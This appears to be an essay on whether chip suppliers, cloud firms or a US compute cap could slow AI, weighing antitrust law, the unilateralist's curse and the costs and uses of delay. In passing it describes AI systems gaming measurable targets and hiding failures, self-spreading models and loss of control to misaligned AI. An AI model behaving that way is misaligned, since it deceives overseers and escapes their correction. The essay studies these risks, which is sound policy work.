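ASML and TSMC mostly talk about keeping up with demand. ASML warned in October that it couldn't meet demand from AI, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has objected to the European Union intervening directly in chip supply chains, as TechNews' *ASML 執行長籲歐盟停止「官僚干預」，扶植本土冠軍企業才是解方* (2026) reports. His objection was about industrial policy, not safety, but it makes him unlikely to ask officials for a halt. The day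 after ASML's warning, as calls to slow AI contributed to a fall in Asian chip shares, TSMC said it saw no sign of weaker demand and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 (박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*).

Some people at the companies that own data centres have been more open to slowing AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who led Microsoft's AI division, said in December 2025 that the company would not keep developing a system that might escape its control. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic, publicly agreed when Amodei proposed an industry-wide slowdown in an essay on 12 September 2026, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Musk could also give Anthropic notice on some of its leases within months, but he would give up much more by doing so than by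 agreeing publicly.

Campaigners have focused more on AI developers than on their suppliers. In September 2025, hunger strikers sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. The London protesters asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say he would pause development if the other laboratories did.

Microsoft has faced a campaign over its role as a supplier, though not over the pace of AI. Current and former employees in a group called No Azure for Apartheid protested for months against its work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft dismissed several of them. Microsoft cut off some services to the military's Unit 8200 after a review prompted by newspaper reports, so it is unclear how much the campaign contributed. Microsoft gave up only part of one customer's business, whereas a campaign to slow AI would be asking ASML or TSMC to give up much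 of its income.

### Acting alone and acting together

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that Amodei's proposal and the other leaders' replies on the same day amounted to an illegal agreement to develop AI more slowly than competition would require. They say this makes a subscription worth less.

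Amodei had anticipated the problem. Fortune reports that he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and said the government need not take part in those conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, and American law generally protects joint lobbying.

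American competition law restricts companies much more when they act together than when they act alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone can usually choose its customers, a right the Supreme Court recognised in *Colgate* (1919), and the exceptions for monopolists are narrow. OpenAI's two pauses therefore carried little antitrust risk, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced a serious risk if they had agreed to pause together.

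If AI companies agreed to slow down together, safety would be a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering endangers the public. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. A shared testing standard would have a better chance in court than an agreement to slow down, because companies could still compete to meet it.

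Under *Twombly* (2007), the subscribers must allege facts that point to an actual agreement, and similar behaviour by rivals does not necessarily mean they made one. Four executives publicly praised the same idea, which is more than parallel behaviour, but doing so did not commit any of them to training less.

Competitors could slow AI most effectively by acting together, but antitrust law discourages them from doing so. Each is free to act alone, though a rival can then undo the effect. As a sole supplier, ASML could act without a partner, so the American rule on agreements would not apply to it. As a dominant company, however, it would face the stricter European rules on refusing to supply.

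### Slowing that nobody intended

If TSMC's cautious investment delayed AI by some months, one company did change the pace, though perhaps not by choice. Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so only in the simple sense, because she had no control over the result. TSMC, however, had full control over its budget. It decided in 2023 to avoid idle factories, and slower AI was a side effect that few people foresaw.

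TSMC had little competition and could have spent a good deal more or less without losing its market position. Its record is therefore evidence against the idea that competition dictates a single speed. The record doesn't prove that TSMC could slow AI on purpose, because an announced slowdown would give customers a reason to fund its rivals.

TSMC's later decisions look more deliberate. 박 reports that the company's own checks on its customers still show more demand than it can meet. TSMC knew this in October 2026, when it left the year's spending plan unchanged. Wei may not want a slower AI industry, but he can foresee one, and people usually hold managers partly responsible for effects they foresaw and accepted.

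### Whether one actor should hold a veto

If ASML's chief executive decided that AI was too dangerous and found a way to stop it, he would be doing so without having been elected, and patients waiting for better medicines or countries hoping to grow richer would have no say. Even people who shared his fears might not want one company to have that power.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) adds a statistical reason for worry that applies even if everyone means well. In its main case, several people can each launch a project, and each estimates its value with some error. The project goes ahead if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic person decides. If any one of them can block the project instead, the decision falls to the most pessimistic. The paper gives the example of the United Nations Security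 Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution.

Let $V$ be the true value of letting AI continue at its present pace, measured in units of a typical error. If $N$ actors can each block it, and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution $F$, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$P = 1 - F(V)^N$$

| Actors able to block | Chance of a block if $V = 1$ | Chance of a block if $V = 2$ |
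|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |

Blocking is a mistake in every cell because continuing is worth more than stopping. When five actors each have a veto and decide independently, a moderately good project is more likely than not to fail.

Bostrom and colleagues advise each actor to consider what it would mean if its vote were decisive. For a would-be blocker, it would mean that everyone else with a veto had considered the same question and was less worried. In their example with four actors, each should act only if its estimate is a full unit past the break-even point. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) likewise concludes that people who can block a project should raise their estimate of its benefits.

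The unilateralist's curse model doesn't fit the actors in the AI supply chain well, because it assumes that everyone acts for the common good. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, makes this point about the model in general. ASML and TSMC have a strong incentive to carry on, because they would lose billions by blocking AI and have no comparable reward for being right. Bostrom and colleagues accept that more deference could make things worse where people already hesitate to act alone. The forum essay also lists people few would want to have deferred, such as Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983.

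The curse also applies to building AI. Several developers can each release a dangerous system, so the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If a release has a true value of −1 and five developers can each decide to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is again 58%. A supplier with a veto would offset some of that optimism. Armstrong thinks society usually manages the curse through negotiation and regulation, but he names future AI as an exception because it is new and poorly regulated and carries a small chance of enormous harm.

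Defenders of a veto can add that continuing to develop AI is also a decision that a few people impose on everyone else, and that a halt is easier to reverse than a catastrophe. But ending a halt doesn't help someone who has already died waiting for a treatment, so the second argument supports a short halt much better than an indefinite one.

A supplier could announce a halt with a fixed end date and let a public body decide whether to extend it. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when a group of American scientists called for a moratorium on some experiments that combined DNA from different species. Researchers observed it until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975. No international body has the authority to make such a decision for AI, so the supplier would have to leave it to a national government, which might order deliveries to resume.

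## Would a slower pace change how the stories end?

A two-year delay might only move a catastrophe from 2035 to 2037. The ending changes only if people use the extra time to do something they would not otherwise have done, such as working out how to make AI systems safe or passing a law that eases the pressure to automate. A company or government that controls a chokepoint can cause a delay, but other people usually decide how to use it.

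The table shows how the three diffuse failure stories might go if one such actor chose differently. It assumes the actor could carry out its decision, which would be very hard in practice.

| Story and change | What stops | What slows | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: TSMC makes no AI chips for two years | Growth in the world's AI hardware | New uses of AI, then research | Systems already in use, and improvements to their software |
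| Critch: Google's cloud refuses fully automated firms | Those firms' use of Google's chips | Their growth, while they move | Automation everywhere else |
| Kulveit and colleagues: the United States caps domestic compute | Growth in American computing power | Replacement of American workers | Automation abroad, government use, AI's influence on culture |

### Christiano's story with no new chips

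In Christiano's story, companies, police forces and legislators come to rely on systems that pursue measurable targets. A halt in TSMC's production would not shut these systems down. A police force that already used one to keep complaints low could go on hiding its failures, and developers could keep improving the software. But computing power for automating anything new would be scarce and expensive.

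How much the halt slowed research would depend on when it began. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a takeoff period running from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost every intellectual task. It lasts 18 months if a developer's compute quadruples every year. Suppose the leading developers have 30% of the world's chips when data centres stop receiving new ones, and keep growing at the old rate for ten months by taking over the rest of the existing chips. If the shortage and the takeoff begin on the same day, Gan's equations imply a takeoff of about 20 months. If the shortage begins ten months earlier, the developers have no more chips to take over when the takeoff starts, and it lasts about 26 months. Two years without new chips would therefore lengthen the takeoff, the stage when time matters most, by between two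 and eight months.

A delay would give people more time to fix flaws in the targets they set for AI systems. But Christiano writes in *What failure looks like* that he is "scared even if we have several years", because the systems would still get better at hitting their targets than people are at choosing them.

He presents the story as what happens if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what their users want. His implied remedy is therefore to solve that problem. No supplier can solve it by withholding chips, and every major developer would have to adopt the solution.

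### Critch's story with one cloud refusing

Google Cloud had roughly an eighth of the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025. If Google refused to serve companies without human managers, those companies could rent from another cloud or keep one human manager who approved whatever the software proposed.

Critch designed his story to survive this kind of interference, and the production web forms no matter which company carries out each step. He also notes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that it is sometimes easier to persuade a whole group not to go to a restaurant than to persuade one member to stay behind. Likewise, a rule covering every cloud company would achieve far more than Google's refusal, and would cost Google less because its rivals could not take the business.

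The refusal would also have to come early. In Critch's fastest version, five automated organisations exist by day 30, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They then begin to build well-defended facilities of their own. A cloud provider that spent three months writing a policy would have little time left to enforce it.

Critch recommends giving the people and AI systems involved strong preferences against pushing humans aside, and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He calls these two kinds of remedy "complementary, and arguably necessary", and says researchers still have to work out how much pressure is tolerable. He also supports a proposal for private regulators to compete at finding good ways to control AI. None of this depends on a single actor, although a large cloud provider could try out a rule that others later copied.

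### The third story with an American cap

A cap on computing power in the United States would do more to interrupt the story by Kulveit and colleagues. It would make AI workers more expensive there, so employers would keep human workers longer. Those workers would still earn wages, pay taxes and buy things, which gives companies and governments a reason to look after them.

But employers and workers also act on what they expect. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies stop training people for work that AI may soon do, and people stop learning it. The skills then disappear before AI can do the work, which makes AI more necessary. A two-year cap would do little to reassure a student choosing a profession that takes ten years to learn, though a cap that people expected to last might.

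AI's influence on culture would continue, because writing a song or keeping someone company takes little computing power per person. The government could also reserve scarce chips for its own police and intelligence services. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to correct another can make people more dependent on the one doing the correcting. In their example, a state that hands out the wealth AI creates gains economic power over citizens whose taxes it no longer needs. A cap on computing power carries a similar danger, because officials would decide which companies could have it.

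Meanwhile, chipmakers would sell other countries the chips that American data centres could not take, so those countries would automate faster. For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI need international coordination.

"Gradual Disempowerment" recommends that statisticians first track AI's share of economic output separately from labour's and capital's, and measure how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. It also suggests compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems owning assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue to support human work. It predicts that these limits will mostly be stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. For the longer run, it proposes faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that act for individual people, and research into how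 a whole society of people and machines could keep serving human interests.

One government could start measuring and taxing AI without waiting for others, but a chip supplier could do neither. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which turns the scenario into a chain of causes, also places much of the work after AI has come into wide use, when governments would have to manage how AI enters society and make sure that people who lose their jobs can still afford to live.

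### Critics who expect people to keep control

The reruns assume that competition would push people out. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts this, as long as AI systems do what their owners want. Even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own the capital, and superhuman AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages too, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. People would also remain the main consumers of culture, so they could reject anything that harmed them. The few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to cooperate. The essay's guess is that all humans losing power to well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among humans.

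These are good reasons to think that some people would remain in charge, but the essay accepts that most people could lose their influence to a small group of owners. It also describes how its optimistic view might prove wrong. Customers may prefer AI products that flatter them and play down distant risks, and companies that sell such products may then drive out more truthful competitors.

The essay also argues that people can deal with gradual problems as they emerge, when they will understand them better and have more capable AI to help. If so, a delay now has less value. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people need working governments and honest public debate to respond, and that AI would by then be weakening both.

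In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences raises a different objection. He points out that the feedback in gradual scenarios always makes the danger worse, so society slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He finds this hard to believe given how people have reacted to earlier technologies. He expects major social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they think is coming. The stories might then end differently even if no supplier intervened. A slower pace would give protest movements more time to organise, but it might also remove the alarm that gets them started.

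In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, another critic is unsure why the scenario in the first part of Christiano's essay is likely enough to worry about. The critic raises three objections but does not claim that any of them is decisive.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

A halt is more useful if a government can extend or repeat it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines what could take that option away. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. He considers an agreement that bans training runs above a certain size, gathers chips into monitored data centres and restricts research that would make the ban easier to evade. He lists 15 developments that could make such an agreement much harder or impossible, and rates how reversible each would be. The last column below, which is not part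 of his paper, applies his list to a company or government that controls a chokepoint in the supply of chips.

| Development | Barnett's rating | Effect on the chokepoint's value |
|---|---|---|
| Governments cannot track existing chips | Difficult to reverse | Lowers it, because those chips keep working |
| Governments cannot track new chip production | Difficult | Removes it if the cause is new suppliers |
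| Developers evade monitoring of their chips | Reversible | Little effect |
| Developers learn to train models across scattered chips | Difficult | Lowers it, because old chips become more useful |
| Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible | Lowers it every year |
| New methods need far less training compute | Almost impossible | Could remove it |
| Restrictions on research fail | Difficult | Lowers it over time |
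| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Removes it for harm that a few copies could do |
| Someone releases such a model | Almost impossible | The same, with many more possible users |
| Someone releases a model that can spread by itself | Almost impossible | The same, even without users |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult | Makes a halt more costly |
| AI companies gain political influence | Reversible | Makes a halt less likely |
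| States refuse international inspection | Reversible | May raise it, because a halt in supply needs fewer inspectors |
| Nobody deters or punishes violations | Reversible | May raise it, for a similar reason |
| AI development spreads to more countries, or the great powers fight | Difficult | Could remove it, for example in a war over Taiwan |

The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he does not explain how he chose them. He also says that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Some of the ratings are more convincing than others.

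His rating for training a dangerous model is convincing. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a developer cannot prove to a rival country that it has deleted every copy. Running such a model takes only a few chips, though training it may take 10,000 to 100,000.

Even so, chip suppliers would keep much of their leverage over more diffuse failures, such as gradual disempowerment. Replacing the world's managers, engineers and civil servants would take an enormous amount of computing power, whereas a handful of chips might be enough to help someone design a weapon. Barnett's list makes the chokepoints look less useful against gradual disempowerment than they are, because he is mainly concerned with models that are dangerous in small numbers or that can help build such models.

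"Difficult" may understate the problem of untracked chips. If 40% of them wore out within five years but algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, the remaining chips could still train much better models than the whole stock could at the start. If someone could gather the roughly 660,000 H100 equivalents that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, those chips could perform $10^{26}$ operations in less than a week at a third of their rated speed.

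By contrast, Barnett's rating of "reversible" seems optimistic for the political influence of AI companies. In the story by Kulveit and colleagues, companies use their profits to win more freedom to automate, which brings them more profit. In Barnett's own chart of how the developments affect one another, company influence worsens society's dependence on AI, and he rates that dependence as difficult to reverse.

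He calls the concentrated chip supply chain a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it with export controls on chipmaking equipment. He also recommends tracking chips, limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would use cloud access instead, and developing ways to verify what chips are doing. He considers the burden of these measures small compared with losing the option to act. Preserving the concentration conflicts with using a chokepoint early. If ASML or TSMC halted supply for two years, its customers would pay for a substitute, and the next halt would be less effective.

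### What a delay could buy

Most of the case for delay is about safety research. In Gan's model, a developer first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows its original development plan several months late. Because its compute quadruples in a year, a year's delay cuts the share of its chips needed for the plan from half to an eighth, leaving more for safety research. Even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

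The 75% figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. If that research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, keeping the monthly risk below his chosen limit would require delaying development by more than a year.

Gan's plan succeeds because compute keeps growing while the developer waits. Under a chip embargo, the developer would have less compute, and every chip for safety research would eventually have to be taken from serving customers or from capability research. Gan also distinguishes the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of each month that a model is in use. Slowing down adds months of use without changing the danger of building the model. The catastrophe he considers is a loss of control to misaligned AI, but the distinction applies even more strongly to the diffuse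 failure stories, in which most of the harm comes from use.

Some critics argue that safety researchers need more advanced models to make progress. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* replies that researchers have put very little effort into theory so far. If theory is not enough, developers could resume work and increase capabilities slowly.

Better safety research would help with Christiano's story, but less with the story by Kulveit and colleagues, in which every AI system may do exactly what its user asks. In that story, the time gained by a slower pace would have to go into law and politics.

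Without such changes, delay would achieve little for workers, as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* illustrates. The plan proposes a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would then take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Semafor describes the aim as a temporary pause in frontier research while the industry builds the means to develop AI safely. Even under this plan, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Most people would still lose the economic role that Kulveit and colleagues think protects them, but they would have several more years to secure another source of income and influence.

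*What happens after we stop AI* proposes using a pause mainly for social reforms. Its suggestions include paying people whose data AI companies use and establishing a right to avoid manipulative technology. These reforms are small compared with the loss of most jobs, but legislators could pass them within a few years.

### What a delay could cost

Some people who might have lived longer with the help of advanced AI would die during a delay. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, weighs these deaths against the benefits of delay. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the population, die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at around 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year's delay would need to lower the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1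 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. He reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, favours a delay of a few years at most.

This reasoning supports a delay only while the risk keeps falling. If a halt gave researchers and legislators an extra year and they did nothing with it, the halt would have led to the deaths without reducing the risk.

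Another worry is that progress would jump when the limits ended, depending on what kept growing in the meantime. If a law banned large training runs but chipmakers kept selling chips, developers would start again with several times as much compute. Gan shows that this buildup also makes a pause harder to enforce. If TSMC stopped making AI chips, no such stockpile would build up, but chipmakers could still build factories during the halt and then produce chips faster than before.

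An American cap would also encourage research to move abroad, because chips and developers could both go there. A halt at TSMC would leave developers with no other source of comparable new chips, but one with fewer chips could still catch up through better algorithms. Carlsmith calculates that a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years if the compute needed for a given result kept halving every eight months. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, it would take about 15 months. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would be working on them with less compute. He guesses that a large group of countries could hold dangerous AI back for at least a few years, which he considers the most valuable years for safety research.

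Carlsmith worries most that a serious international effort would concentrate power. Whoever enforced it would need to watch data centres and perhaps researchers around the world, and might end up as the only developer of advanced AI. This objection is especially serious in the diffuse failure stories, because the harm people are trying to prevent is their own loss of power. A supplier's refusal needs less surveillance, because chips that were never made don't have to be monitored, but it leaves the decision with one company or its government.

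### What the actor would have to do with the time

For Christiano's story to end differently, people would have to find ways to judge AI systems by results the systems cannot easily distort. For example, a city could survey residents about crime instead of counting complaints that a police system helps to record. Officials would also have to act on the survey even when the complaint figures made them look better.

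To change the ending of Critch's story, all cloud providers and major economies would have to apply a rule on fully automated companies before those companies own factories and power plants. In the story by Kulveit and colleagues, people would have to secure income and political power that do not depend on their work, and do so while governments still rely on their taxes.

ASML and TSMC cannot do any of this themselves. They could set a condition for resuming supply, such as a law on automated companies, but a government would probably find it easier to order them to resume than to pass the law. If supply returned with no new rules, the same companies would compete as before.

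The United States government is better placed because it can limit computing power while it writes laws. It could also test each new generation of models before letting developers continue, which Carlsmith prefers to one long pause. He thinks a national regulator could do this more easily than an international one, because rival countries would not trust shared inspectors with their developers' secrets. Congress would have to pass the laws before the cap ended, and companies that wanted more chips would lobby against both the laws and the cap.
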